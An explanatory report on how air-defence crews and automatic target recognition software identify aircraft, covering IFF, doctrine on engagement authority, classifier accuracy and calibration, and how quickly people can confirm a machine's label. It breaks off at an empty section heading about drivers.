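# Machine speed and human judgement in identifying and engaging military targets

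## How targets are identified and who decides to engage

Target identification means working out what an object detected by a sensor is, which side it belongs to and whether it is a threat. Gunners and pilots once did this by eye. Guided weapons now reach well beyond the distance at which people can tell aircraft apart by sight, so crews rely on radar, infrared cameras and radio signals, and on software that interprets them. Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects in sensor data and assigns them to a class or type. Engineers call it "aided" when a person checks the result. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on the field, describes the usual design. A first stage scans the data for anything unusual. A classifier, which is a program usually trained on labelled examples, then rejects false detections and sorts the rest into categories. It gives each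 answer a confidence score, which may not match how often the classifier is right.

Targeting mistakes kill people on the shooter's own side as well as bystanders. Friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Who Goes There* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research arm of the US Congress. Misidentification is only one cause. The US Army attributed 45 per cent of 58 direct-fire friendly fire cases in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam to poor coordination, and 26 per cent to mistaken targets.

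### From first radar return to firing

Suppose an air-defence battery's radar detects an aircraft the crew wasn't expecting. At first, the crew knows little more than that something is there. As further echoes arrive, the system joins them into a track, a record of one moving object's position, speed and presumed identity. If a radar plane has tracked the aircraft since takeoff from an enemy airfield, few would doubt whose it is. But the Office of Technology Assessment points out that a radar can lose an aircraft behind mountains or merge its echo with that of a friendly plane nearby. When a separate echo reappears, nobody can say any longer which airfield the aircraft came from.

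The next step is classification, which moves from broad categories to specific ones. For ground vehicles, *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* (Ratches, 2011) begins with distinguishing targets from clutter, then tracked vehicles from wheeled ones, then tanks from trucks, and then an American M1 from a Soviet-designed T-72. The most specific level is identifying the individual vehicle that planted a roadside bomb. An aircraft might be classified first as a jet, then as a fighter, and then as a particular model. Radar can help by detecting a feature that the eye cannot see. The spinning compressor blades of a jet engine reflect radar waves and shift their frequency slightly, in a pattern characteristic of that engine. This method identifies only the engine, and the military C-17 transport and the civilian Boeing 757 can carry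 the same one.

The crew still has to classify the track as friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. One aid is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which an interrogator sends a coded query to the aircraft. If the aircraft is friendly and has a working transponder, the transponder sends back a reply, which appears on the radar screen. In the encrypted mode, the transponder ignores any query with the wrong code, so an enemy cannot trick friendly aircraft into revealing themselves. A valid reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is poor evidence that it is hostile, since it may be neutral or a friend with a broken transponder. The newer Mode 5 version has the same limitation. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes it as a way to identify friendly platforms that carry a transponder, with other techniques needed for everyone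 else.

Without an IFF reply, crews rely on other evidence. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-01*, the US doctrine for air and missile defence (cited here in a pre-2023 edition), separates positive from procedural identification. Positive identification rests on physical evidence such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or a radar signature. Procedural identification rests on whether the aircraft follows airspace rules, such as those on corridor, height and heading. An aircraft that follows the rules counts as a friend, while one that breaks them may count as hostile if nothing positively identifies it. Crews may also extend one aircraft's label to others flying in formation with it, a method the doctrine describes as "guilt by association". A friendly fighter chasing an enemy could be mislabelled this way.

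The Joint Chiefs of Staff distinguish three kinds of authority. The first lets a unit assign an identity, such as hostile. The authority to commit lets it prepare, for example by sending up a fighter or pointing a missile battery. The authority to engage lets it use a weapon against a particular target. A hostile label therefore does not by itself permit anyone to shoot. Even when one unit has the authority both to commit and to engage, the doctrine treats the decision to engage as separate.

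How the crew treats an unknown depends on its rules of engagement, which reflect the relative harm of shooting a friend or neutral and of letting an enemy through. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasts two cases. An aircraft carrier is a single target of enormous value, so in wartime its defenders treat an approaching aircraft as hostile unless it can show otherwise. Defenders of a wide area have further layers of missiles and fighters behind them, and they assume that an unknown may be friendly until they have positive evidence against it.

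The crew then fires or holds fire. Modern weapons nearly always go where their operators aim them, and the first shot is often fatal, so most errors happen before this point. The whole sequence may last only seconds. The decision window is the time between the first usable data on a target and the last moment when firing or holding fire can still affect the outcome.

### Type, identity and intent

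Identifying an aircraft as an Su-25 does not establish that it is an enemy, though the two judgements are easily confused. During the Cold War, type was a mostly safe guide to allegiance, because NATO forces had NATO weapons and Warsaw Pact forces had Warsaw Pact weapons. It is much less safe now. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-25, a Soviet-designed ground-attack jet. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as France and the same Soviet tanks as Syria, both members of the coalition against it. A classifier can identify a model with 99 per cent confidence without establishing which side owns the aircraft. If each side has the same number of Su-25s in the air, knowing only the type leaves the crew with a 50 per cent chance that the aircraft is hostile. Finer detail sometimes helps, because two air forces may fit the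 same airframe with different engines, weapons or radios.

Differing uses of the word "identification" add to the confusion. Ratches uses it to mean naming the model, such as an M1 or a T-72. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use it to mean determining whether an unknown contact is friendly or hostile, and they reserve "combat identification" for a characterisation accurate enough to support an engagement decision. So software said to "identify" aircraft in a fraction of a second may be naming the model without determining whose aircraft it is.

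Intent is even harder to identify. An enemy aircraft may be attacking, fleeing or on its way home. Ratches counts identifying intent among the most difficult tasks for automated sensing, and writes that soldiers once needed only to detect a person but must now also judge whether that person means harm. US rules always allow a unit to defend itself against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent, but the evidence for these is behaviour and circumstances, which a library of radar signatures does not contain.

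### Which steps the software performs

Air-defence crews have handed parts of this sequence to software for decades. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx ship-defence gun, the US Navy's Aegis system, the Army's Patriot missile system and Harpy-class loitering munitions among weapons that can select and engage targets on their own under defined conditions. How much the crew still does depends on the system's setting. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita found that Aegis and Patriot offer closely matching settings, roughly as follows.

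| Setting | Software | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Detects and tracks the aircraft | Assigns an identity from position, speed, IFF and electronic emissions |
| Automatic identification | Also assigns the identity | Chooses what to engage |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Also picks out the threatening targets | Orders each engagement |
| Automatic engagement | Also fires at threats that meet preset criteria | Can halt the engagement |

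According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, automatic identification with "no man in the loop" reduces the crew's workload and saves time in a crowded sky. They acknowledge that it can also lead to friendly fire, attacks on civilians and accidentally protecting an enemy that the software has labelled a friend.

In the semi-automatic setting, a person approves or rejects the machine's identification or recommendation in a confirmation step. Decision support systems work the same way. The software gathers data and recommends targets or actions, and a person formally decides. A person is "in the loop" when nothing fires without their approval, and "on the loop" when the machine proceeds unless they stop it. In automatic engagement, the last row of the table, the person is on the loop.

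Official usage is less clear-cut. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes a US directive that classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. That wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised". These terms correspond roughly to having a human in the loop and on the loop, respectively.

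*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes the targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine defines current human-in-the-loop systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions", and it foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and a human monitors them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine's distinction is hard to apply when an operator confirms a target that software has selected. In a semi-automatic system, the software finds the aircraft, labels it hostile and presents it as a target before the operator starts the engagement, so it is not obvious whether the operator or the software "initiated" it.

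### What the person who confirms can see

The person who confirms a target is at a disadvantage partly because people are slower than the software. Ratches reported in 2011 that aided target recognition had cut the time needed to acquire targets to about a tenth of what people needed working alone, and classifiers have improved considerably since.

The operator's other disadvantage is access to the data, because the software and the operator generally receive different versions of what the sensor collected. In an example from *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the software takes in images at 14 bits per pixel and 120 frames a second, while the operator watches 8-bit video at 30 frames a second. The software therefore gets seven times as much data per pixel each second, and can distinguish 16,384 shades against the operator's 256. With synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture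 from many echoes, the software may work on complex numbers that hold both the strength and the phase of each return, while the operator sees an image of the strength alone.

How much this matters depends on the sensor. If software draws a box around a supposed tank in an infrared picture, the operator can look inside the box and disagree. Nobody can judge the frequency shift from a compressor blade by eye, so the screen often shows a symbol on a track instead, perhaps with a score beside it. The operator can then test the label only against other information, such as course, height, IFF and the flights expected in the area.

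Operators can rely on a machine's output too much or too little. Automation bias means relying on it more than its reliability warrants. This produces errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong prompt (the operator approves a "hostile" label although the aircraft is sending a valid friendly reply), and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because no prompt came (an attacker gets through because the software never flagged it). *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes a weak form, in which the operator never consults the contradicting evidence, from a strong form, in which the operator is aware of it and follows the machine anyway. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when its reliability warrants following it, and often sets in after people have seen the machine make a mistake. Simply training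 crews to distrust the software can therefore lead them to reject output they should follow.

Jovchevski and colleagues count an error as automation bias only if the operator had access to contradicting evidence, so an operator who approves a wrong label with nothing available to contradict it does not count as biased. Their definition would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. In both cases the approval is no better a safeguard than a biased one, but the fault lies in the available evidence or the workload, and a more sceptical operator would not fix it.

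Under semi-automatic engagement, the operator can refuse and counts as "in the loop" on the ordinary definition. But the operator may have only a few seconds to respond, with only a symbol and a score to go on. Many governments and campaigners want people to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a standard with no agreed definition. Whether this kind of approval could meet it depends on whether someone who only confirms is still deciding, a question that measurements, experiments and accident records can help to answer.

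## How fast and how well machines recognise an aircraft type

Suppose the unexpected aircraft is an Su-25. Software can identify it from a camera image or a radar echo. The physics is quite different, but engineers build the two kinds of classifier in much the same way, and the photographic kind is easier to follow.

### Training a classifier on photographs

A developer first needs pictures labelled with the correct aircraft type. *Military Aircraft Detection Dataset* (Nakamura, 2020) contains 12,008 images of 43 military types, gathered from Wikimedia Commons and Google Image Search, with a box marking each aircraft. That averages about 280 images per type. The developer trains the classifier on most of the pictures, keeps a small validation set for tuning, and holds back a test set until the end.

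The usual classifier is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic with up to millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network turns each picture into one score per type. The training program compares the scores with the label, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A common measure of error is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave the correct type. If the network is shown a photograph of an Su-25 and gives the correct type a probability of 0.2, the error is 1.61, compared with 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. The program goes through the whole collection many times until the error on the validation set stops falling.

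The network learns to recognise an Su-25 from training pictures, without anyone having to describe the aircraft. Its early layers learn to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers to combinations of these, which engineers call features. For the Su-25, the features might include long, nearly straight wings and engines set tight against the fuselage. They might also include things that merely tend to appear alongside Su-25s in the training pictures, such as a certain camouflage or a concrete apron. It is hard to tell from the weights which of these features the network relies on.

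Say the final scores for a new picture are 5 for the Su-25, 2 for the American A-10 and 1 for the MiG-31. Many classifiers turn scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

p(Su-25) = e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 0.936

The A-10 gets 0.047 and the MiG-31 gets 0.017. The operator would see "Su-25, 0.94". Some detectors instead score each type separately between 0 and 1, so the scores need not add up to one.

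The developer also sets a threshold, say 0.5, below which the software reports nothing. Recall is the share of real Su-25s that the software finds and labels correctly. Precision is the share of its "Su-25" labels that are right, and it depends partly on how common Su-25s are among the test pictures. Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall, so a recall figure means little without the precision at the same threshold.

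### Results on photographs

A study presented at a NATO conference in 2023 applied this method to photographs of many military types. It used YOLOv5, from the "you only look once" family of detectors, which locate and classify objects in a single pass. Recall varied widely by type and was 1.00 for the SR-71 but 0.20 for the MiG-31. Differences in appearance may explain some of the gap. The SR-71, a retired American spy plane, looks like almost no other aircraft, while the MiG-31, a Russian interceptor, closely resembles the older MiG-25.

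But each figure is based on only a few test images. With five test images per type, a recall of 1.00 would mean five out of five, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 100 per cent. A recall of 0.20 would mean one out of five, with an interval of about 1 to 72 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, nobody could be sure from such small samples that the detector was better at recognising SR-71s, although it seems likely.

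The researchers later added the Su-25 to the detector using 140 images. Collecting that many photographs of a well-known aircraft takes perhaps an afternoon, which suggests that a developer can add a type with little work. Showing that the new label is reliable is much harder with so few images. If a developer held back a tenth of them for testing, a perfect score on those 14 pictures would still be compatible with a true recall of 77 per cent.

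In *Automated Classification of Military Aircraft Using Deep Neural Networks*, Mukherjee, Zahra and colleagues (2025) trained a newer detector, YOLOv10, on 74 military types, including the F-35, B-52 and Rafale. Precision was 82 per cent, so roughly one label in five was wrong. Recall was 66.4 per cent, so the detector missed or mislabelled about a third of the aircraft. Mukherjee and colleagues say the main area for improvement is telling visually similar aircraft apart. These figures don't show how much better YOLOv10 is than the 2023 detector, because the two studies used different pictures and aircraft types.

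### Recognising engine blades in a radar echo

Radar classifiers work at distances where a camera shows a dot or nothing. One method uses the flicker that a turning engine adds to the echo. A simulation by Park, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Extended High Resolution Range Profile-Jet Engine Modulation Analysis with Signal Eccentricity*, illustrates the calculation. The American B-1B bomber's engines have 17 blades in the first compressor stage. At 6,000 revolutions a minute, or 100 a second, a blade moves into the next one's position 1,700 times a second, or once every 0.59 milliseconds, and the echo flickers at that rate.

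The flicker rate alone doesn't give the number of blades, because it rises and falls with the throttle. The software therefore also looks for the slower repetition that comes with each complete turn. The time for one turn divided by the time between flickers gives the number of blades at any engine speed. Here, 10 milliseconds divided by 0.59 milliseconds is 17. The other aircraft in the simulation was the Global Hawk surveillance drone, whose engine has 23 blades. Park and colleagues recovered its flicker rate, an estimate of its blade length and the fact that its number of blades was odd.

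A Korean dissertation, *(A) study on the aircraft target classification and localization with ground radar*, treats the engine's signature as a way to classify the engine "and therefore the aircraft". But identifying the engine does not identify the aircraft when different types share an engine, as the C-17 and the Boeing 757 can.

The method also depends on the viewing angle, because the echo's frequency shifts with a blade's speed towards or away from the radar. In *Examination of Drone Micro-Doppler and JEM/HERM Signatures*, Markow and Balleri simulated a small four-rotor drone as the radar's line of sight moved from edge-on to the rotors to directly above or below them. The separate frequency lines produced by the blades collapsed into the single line of the drone's body. They add that a fuller model, including the way blades interrupt the beam, would probably have kept some of the lines.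 When a jet is seen from the side, the walls of the engine intake also hide the compressor.

Propeller speed also matters. When Markow and Balleri pointed a radar at a real quadcopter with blades turning about 80 times a second, lines appeared at multiples of 80 hertz, but slight differences in speed smeared some of them. The line expected at 320 hertz spread faintly to about 310 and 330. Helicopters are probably easier to recognise because their rotors are large and exposed. *Characterization of Helicopter Rotor Blade Modulation in UHF and Microwave Bands* (2026) measured three military helicopters, including the CH-53 and the Tiger, and found a distinct pattern for each, but it studied only the signal and did not test a classifier.

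### Recognising the shape of an echo

The other main radar method uses a high-resolution range profile, a graph of echo strength against distance. If an aircraft is flying towards the radar, the echo from its nose returns slightly before the echo from its tail. A radar with fine enough resolution can separate these echoes, along with those from engine intakes, wing roots and other strong reflectors. The smallest distance the radar can resolve is c/(2B), where c is the speed of light and B is the range of frequencies it transmits. Park and colleagues used 150 megahertz, which gives a resolution of one metre. At the angle they chose, the Global Hawk stretched 13.3 metres along the line of sight, and its echo covered about 14 one-metre cells.

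Park and colleagues then combined the two methods by looking for the cell with the strongest flicker. In the Global Hawk, this was nine cells behind the nose, and the engine's true position was 8.5 metres behind it. In the B-1B, it was 32 cells behind the nose, and the true distance was 31.5 metres. Knowing the engine's position makes the engine much more informative, since two aircraft with the same engine seldom carry it in the same place. But both simulated aircraft were stationary, and the researchers expected a real aircraft's motion to blur the result.

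A range profile contains much less information than a photograph. Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) explain in *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* that it adds together everything at the same distance, so two reflectors on opposite wingtips can end up in one cell. Different targets can therefore produce similar profiles, and one target produces very different profiles as it turns. However, a radar can obtain a profile, which is a short list of numbers, in a brief look, whereas synthetic aperture radar has to collect echoes for longer to build an image. A classifier learns from these lists of echo strengths in the same way as it learns from photographs.

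### From milliseconds to the whole delay

Machines process aircraft images and radar profiles far faster than any person can. Mukherjee and colleagues measured 3.8 milliseconds per image for their detector, or about 260 images a second. For radar, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, report only the total time for their whole simulated test set, which was 3.83 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Their network performs about 340 million arithmetic operations per profile, a trivial load for such a card.

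These times cover only the classifier's calculation, which starts once the data are in memory. A radar pulse takes 0.7 milliseconds to reach an aircraft 100 kilometres away and return. Park and colleagues then needed 20 milliseconds of echoes to capture two turns of the engine, five times as long as the photographic detector took to process a picture. A rotating antenna adds a much longer delay. If it turns once every ten seconds, the radar's first look at an aircraft that appears just after the beam has passed will come nearly ten seconds later, and a classifier that combines ten looks will need at least another minute and a half of data.

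A camera running at 30 frames a second produces a new picture every 33 milliseconds. If compressing the video, sending it by radio and displaying it together take half a second, the classifier accounts for under 1 per cent of the time from light reaching the camera to the operator seeing the label. Making the classifier ten times faster would therefore barely shorten the delay. With satellite pictures, the wait for the satellite to pass overhead and send down its data can be longer than all the other delays.

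A claim that software identifies an aircraft "in milliseconds" is usually true only of the classifier, because the whole system takes longer. The classifier's speed matters most when there are many objects to check, because one computer can work through hundreds of tracks in the time a person takes to look at one.

### Where accuracy stands

Radar results from 2026 look better than the photographic ones, but the tasks differ too much to compare them directly. Zhao and colleagues tested a network on simulated profiles of 12 aircraft types and on real measurements of three. They added artificial noise and jamming (radio signals that an enemy transmits to hide a target or create false ones) to both.

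Other researchers use satellite radar images. The main public collection of aircraft in such images, SAR-AIRcraft-1.0, has 16,463 examples from a Chinese satellite with one-metre resolution. According to *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025), its named classes are all airliners, such as the Boeing 737 and the Airbus A330, and one more class covers everything else. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) used six of the classes to test learning from very few examples. Drones can also be classified by the radio signals they emit, as in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025).

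| Data | Types | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 74 military aircraft | 82% precision, 66.4% recall | Mukherjee and colleagues |
| Simulated range profiles, with jamming | 12 aircraft | 94% accuracy | Zhao and colleagues |
| Measured range profiles, with added jamming | 3 aircraft | 96% accuracy | Zhao and colleagues |
| Satellite radar images, 10 training examples per type | 6 aircraft classes | 63.5% accuracy | *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method* |
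| Radio signals | 25 drones | 95% accuracy | *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning* |

Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time with three types and 8 per cent of the time with 12, so the 94 per cent is arguably the more impressive of the two range-profile results, although it comes from simulated aircraft. The 63.5 per cent is a poor guide to the best that satellite radar can do, but it may be the most relevant figure for a newly seen enemy aircraft, of which an air force might have only ten images.

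Public radar data includes few fighters, so *Air target classification using high resolution range profiles* had to simulate its profiles of the F-22, Su-57 and MiG-29 from three-dimensional computer models. It then checked the method against published measurements of the An-26 transport, the Yak-42 airliner and a Cessna business jet. A good match on a Cessna is some evidence that the simulation works, but a stealth fighter is a much harder test because its shape and coatings are designed to weaken its radar echo. Military aircraft are better represented in overhead photographs. The MAR20 collection, for example, includes the Su-24, C-17 and P-3C, according to *Beyond Open Vocabulary* (2026).

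Military classifiers may well do better than these public results, since their developers have better data. Schachter (2020), in *Automatic target recognition*, writes that only governments and defence companies have fleets of collection aircraft and access to foreign military targets. He also notes that in published papers developers normally test their own systems, whereas decisions on deployment rest on independent tests, blind tests and field trials. The public results are therefore a poor guide to how well the best military systems perform, and they probably overstate how well the published software would perform in combat.

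### Aircraft missing from the training set

An ordinary classifier can only choose from the types on its list. If the developer of the three-type example had left out the Su-25, a picture of one would still produce scores for the A-10 and the MiG-31, and softmax would still make their probabilities add up to one. Scores of 4 and 1 would yield "A-10, 0.95", and nobody could tell from that number that the label was wrong. Changing the threshold helps little when an unlisted type scores as high as a listed one.

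Most standard tests never expose this problem. *FIKA-Bench* (2026) covers tests of recognition among similar-looking categories, including the widely used FGVC-Aircraft set, and finds that most are closed, meaning that every test picture belongs to a type on the list. They also use public data, so a system with web access might find the original picture and its caption.

Researchers have responded with "open-set" classifiers, which can label an aircraft "unknown". Zhao and colleagues used a method called OpenMax. For each known type, it calculates the average position of correctly classified examples in the network's feature space and how far they typically lie from it. If a new profile is unusually far from the types it most resembles, OpenMax moves some of the probability assigned to those types to "unknown". They trained the software on nine of their 12 aircraft and treated the other three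 as unknown. It classified 99.75 per cent of the known aircraft as known.

Their other main figure, an AUROC of 90.5 per cent, means that the software rates a random unknown profile as less familiar than a random known one about nine times in ten. This is encouraging, but neither figure gives the share of unknown aircraft that passed as a familiar type at the chosen threshold. That share matters most to a crew, and a threshold that accepts nearly every known aircraft could also accept many unknown ones. The drone study reports 96 per cent accuracy in its open-set test, which suggests that the approach can work outside radar too.

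Once someone has identified an unfamiliar aircraft, the developer still has to teach the classifier the new type. Training only on the new examples tends to erase what the classifier learned from the old ones, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. *P-SER* (Wang, Zhao and Wang, 2026) kept a shared network and added a small module for each new batch of types, without storing any old examples. On both a simulated and a measured data set, its average accuracy was about 2 percentage points above that of the next-best method, and it used at most a third as many parameters as that method. It was applied mainly to ships, whose profiles change more slowly with angle than those of aircraft.

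### Unusual angles, bad weather and jamming

Photographs of aircraft on Wikimedia Commons tend to be taken close up and in decent light, at air shows and on runways. An Su-25 is about 14 metres across. At ten kilometres, through a lens with a ten-degree field of view, it would fill about 15 pixels of a picture 1,920 pixels wide. If a classifier trained on pictures in which the aircraft filled half the frame, its test score is very weak evidence of how well it would recognise one this small. Developers can shrink, rotate, blur and darken the training pictures, which helps with conditions they thought to imitate, but rotating a side view doesn't show the underside of the aircraft.

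Angle is an even bigger problem for range profiles. Brient and colleagues gave the classifier the direction the target was pointing, and accuracy rose by about 7 per cent on average across three data sets of ships and military vehicles. A radar doesn't measure that angle directly, so they estimated it from the target's track by subtracting the direction from radar to target from the direction of travel, with a typical error of a few degrees. On the data set they considered more reliable, the accuracy of one network classifying sequences of ship profiles rose from 80 to 90 per cent with either true or estimated angles.

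Brient and colleagues saw a far larger improvement on their other ship data set, from 65 to more than 95 per cent, but they suspect that the angle itself revealed which ship it was, because some ships appeared mostly at certain angles. Aircraft would also be a harder case than ships because they bank and climb, and in a hard turn the nose points well away from the direction of travel.

Fog, snow and darkness degrade photographs, and the US Army found in tests that its Maven targeting software was less accurate in snow. Weather affects radar much less, but noise and jamming interfere with it. Zhao and colleagues trained their network to separate the aircraft's echo from the jamming before classifying it. When the jamming and the noise each carried ten times the energy of the echo, accuracy on the 12 simulated types was about 76 per cent, compared with 94 per cent on the test set as a whole.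 That is a strong result for such poor data. However, the test used the same four kinds of jamming as the training, and an enemy has good reason to develop new ones.

### Decoys

A decoy only has to reproduce the features that the classifier uses. Wang and colleagues describe how groups of simple radar reflectors produce a few strong peaks that look much like a ship's, and can even make up most of the energy in the profile. To tell the two apart, they use a dictionary of how basic shapes reflect radar waves. When the network's confidence is too low to separate ship from reflector, the software compares the strongest peaks with the dictionary and may correct the label. It checks only these doubtful cases, so it would miss a decoy that the network classified as a ship with high confidence.

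The same reasoning applies to an inflatable Su-25 on an airfield. Training on pictures of known decoys would help against those decoys. A second sensor is probably a better defence, because a decoy that looks real in a camera image may have no hot engine for an infrared sensor to detect. However, an enemy can add a heater.

### Confidence scores that do not match hit rates

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 94 of every 100 labels with a score of 0.94 are correct. Training doesn't guarantee this. The error measure is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct type, and it keeps falling as p approaches one. A network that already labels its training pictures correctly can therefore keep reducing the error by raising its scores, which then exceed its accuracy on new pictures.

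To measure the mismatch, a developer sorts test results into groups by score and compares each group's average score with the share of its labels that are right. If 1,000 labels have an average score of 0.95 and 800 are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. The average gap over all groups, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. Overall accuracy doesn't show this error, because two classifiers that are both right 94 per cent of the time can give very different scores to their mistakes. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall for their radar classifier but no calibration error.

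A simple correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one number before applying softmax. The developer chooses the number that makes the probabilities fit the validation set best. Dividing the earlier scores of 5, 2 and 1 by two changes "Su-25, 0.94" to "Su-25, 0.74". The order of the types stays the same, so the classifier makes as many mistakes as before, but the probability shown to the operator better reflects the chance of a mistake.

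The correction works only for data like the validation set. A number chosen on clear daytime photographs may be badly wrong in haze, and no single number can fix the score of an aircraft that isn't on the list. To learn how often a score of 0.94 is correct on a particular front, a military would need to record the scores its software gives there and later find out what each aircraft was, which is difficult when the aircraft has flown away or been shot down over enemy territory.

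## How long people need, and how long an engagement allows

People also recognise things fast, provided the category is broad. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed unfamiliar photographs for 20 milliseconds each and asked viewers to respond according to whether each one contained an animal. From about 150 milliseconds after the flash, electrodes on the scalp picked up a signal specific to one of the two kinds of picture, so the brain had begun to tell them apart by then. Viewers got about 94 per cent of the answers right, according to *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes*. The YOLOv10 detector processed a photograph in about a fortieth of those 150 milliseconds, but a delay that short would hardly ever affect the outcome of an engagement.

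### What a glance can tell

*The power of the feed-forward sweep* describes an experiment designed to check whether the brain signal merely reflected some ordinary difference between the pictures, such as more green in the animal photographs. Viewers looked for animals in one block of pictures and for vehicles in the next, so the same photograph of a lorry was a target in one block and a distraction in the other. The article treats early recognition as high-level and puts its timing in humans at 150 to 170 milliseconds.

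Practice doesn't seem to shorten the time people need to categorise a scene. Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on one set of photographs for three weeks, but the participants categorised those no faster than new ones. Years of drill probably wouldn't get an air-defence operator below 150 milliseconds either, though they should help the operator tell similar aircraft apart.

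*Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture* (Potter, Wyble and colleagues, 2013) reports a much shorter figure. Viewers saw six or 12 photographs in quick succession, for between 13 and 80 milliseconds each, and said whether one of them had matched a short description, such as a bear catching fish. They did better than chance even at 13 milliseconds, and even when they read the description only after the pictures had gone. Other researchers later got the same result with photographs. But when they put dense patterns of coloured lines before and after the target picture instead, viewers did no better than chance at 13 or 27 milliseconds, and succeeded only at 53. A photograph with a lot of empty sky may not fully wipe out the image before it, so some of the original viewers may have been working from an image that lingered after the picture had left the screen.

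Even if 13 milliseconds is right, it isn't a recognition time. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* explains that such displays measure how long the visual system needs to take in a picture, not how long it then takes to process it. Similarly, a camera's exposure time is a poor guide to how long the film takes to develop. Comparing the 13 milliseconds with the detector's 3.8 therefore doesn't show that people nearly keep up.

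"Animal" is also an easy category. *Rapid gist perception of meaningful real-life scenes* distinguishes levels of categorisation such as animal, dog and golden retriever, and the task changes with the level. The flash experiments make it very plausible that people can recognise an aircraft at a glance, but they are weak evidence that people can identify it as an Su-25 that quickly.

### From recognition to response

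Moving a finger adds about another tenth of a second. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues, 2012) puts the earliest responses in the animal task at 250 to 270 milliseconds. People can move their eyes sooner than their hands. When two pictures appeared side by side, people took 228 milliseconds on average to look at the one with the animal, and the fastest reliable glances took about 120 milliseconds, according to *Differential Visual Processing of Animal Images, with and without Conscious Awareness*.

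People take longer to choose when they have more options. A rule of thumb called Hick's law puts the reaction time at a + b log₂ n, where n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time spent seeing and moving, and b is the time added each time n doubles. If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds, picking one of two labels takes 0.35 seconds and picking one of eight takes 0.65 seconds. Approving or rejecting a machine's identification is a choice between two options, so an operator can complete the confirmation step in well under a second without checking anything.

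Trained aircraft recognition is harder than either task. In *Multi-Media Solutions for Aircraft Recognition Training in the Royal Air Force* (1996), Moss and Pearce write that crews must often decide whether to fire in a split second, after a very brief glimpse, while aircraft designs grow more alike. They complain that the pictures in aviation magazines are too good to prepare anyone for combat. A classifier trained on air-show photographs has much the same problem.

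Experts can detect more when they look for longer. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites an experiment in which radiologists saw each X-ray for a quarter of a second. They detected 70 per cent of the obvious cancers and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they detected 98 and 74 per cent. A glance was therefore enough to find most of the obvious cancers, but fewer than half of the subtle ones they could find with unlimited time.

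The closest military measurement is decades old. *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) asked 12 people to find a mobile missile launcher in radar images that also contained two support vehicles. On open ground, correct searches took 3.2 seconds on average and people picked the right spot 95 per cent of the time. Among scattered pines and bushes, the figures were 8.4 seconds and 63 per cent. None of the 12 had used radar operationally, so practised analysts might well be quicker.

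See and colleagues also tried the task with software that drew four boxes on each image. In the cluttered scenes, people needed 4.4 seconds when the boxes covered all three vehicles, but 14.5 seconds when all four boxes were wrong. Presumably they examined and dismissed the boxes before searching for themselves. The time an operator needs therefore depends on whether the machine is right, which the operator doesn't know at the start.

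### Putting the target in context

Finding a launcher is only the first part of situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on around you well enough to work out what to do. In the standard model, Mica Endsley divides it into perception, comprehension and projection. For an air-defence crew, perception might be noticing a track at 3,000 metres with no IFF reply. Comprehension would be realising that the aircraft has left the civilian corridor and is descending towards a friendly ship. Projection would be working out that it will be within weapons range of the ship in 40 seconds. Each level builds on the one before, and a crew that sees only "hostile, 0.94" has to go through all three to check the label.

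Some steps in identifying an aircraft take time, however quick the observer is. A turn or a descent shows up only after several seconds of tracking, and an observer who asks another unit whether it has a flight in the area has to wait for the answer.

### Drivers and the three and seven seconds

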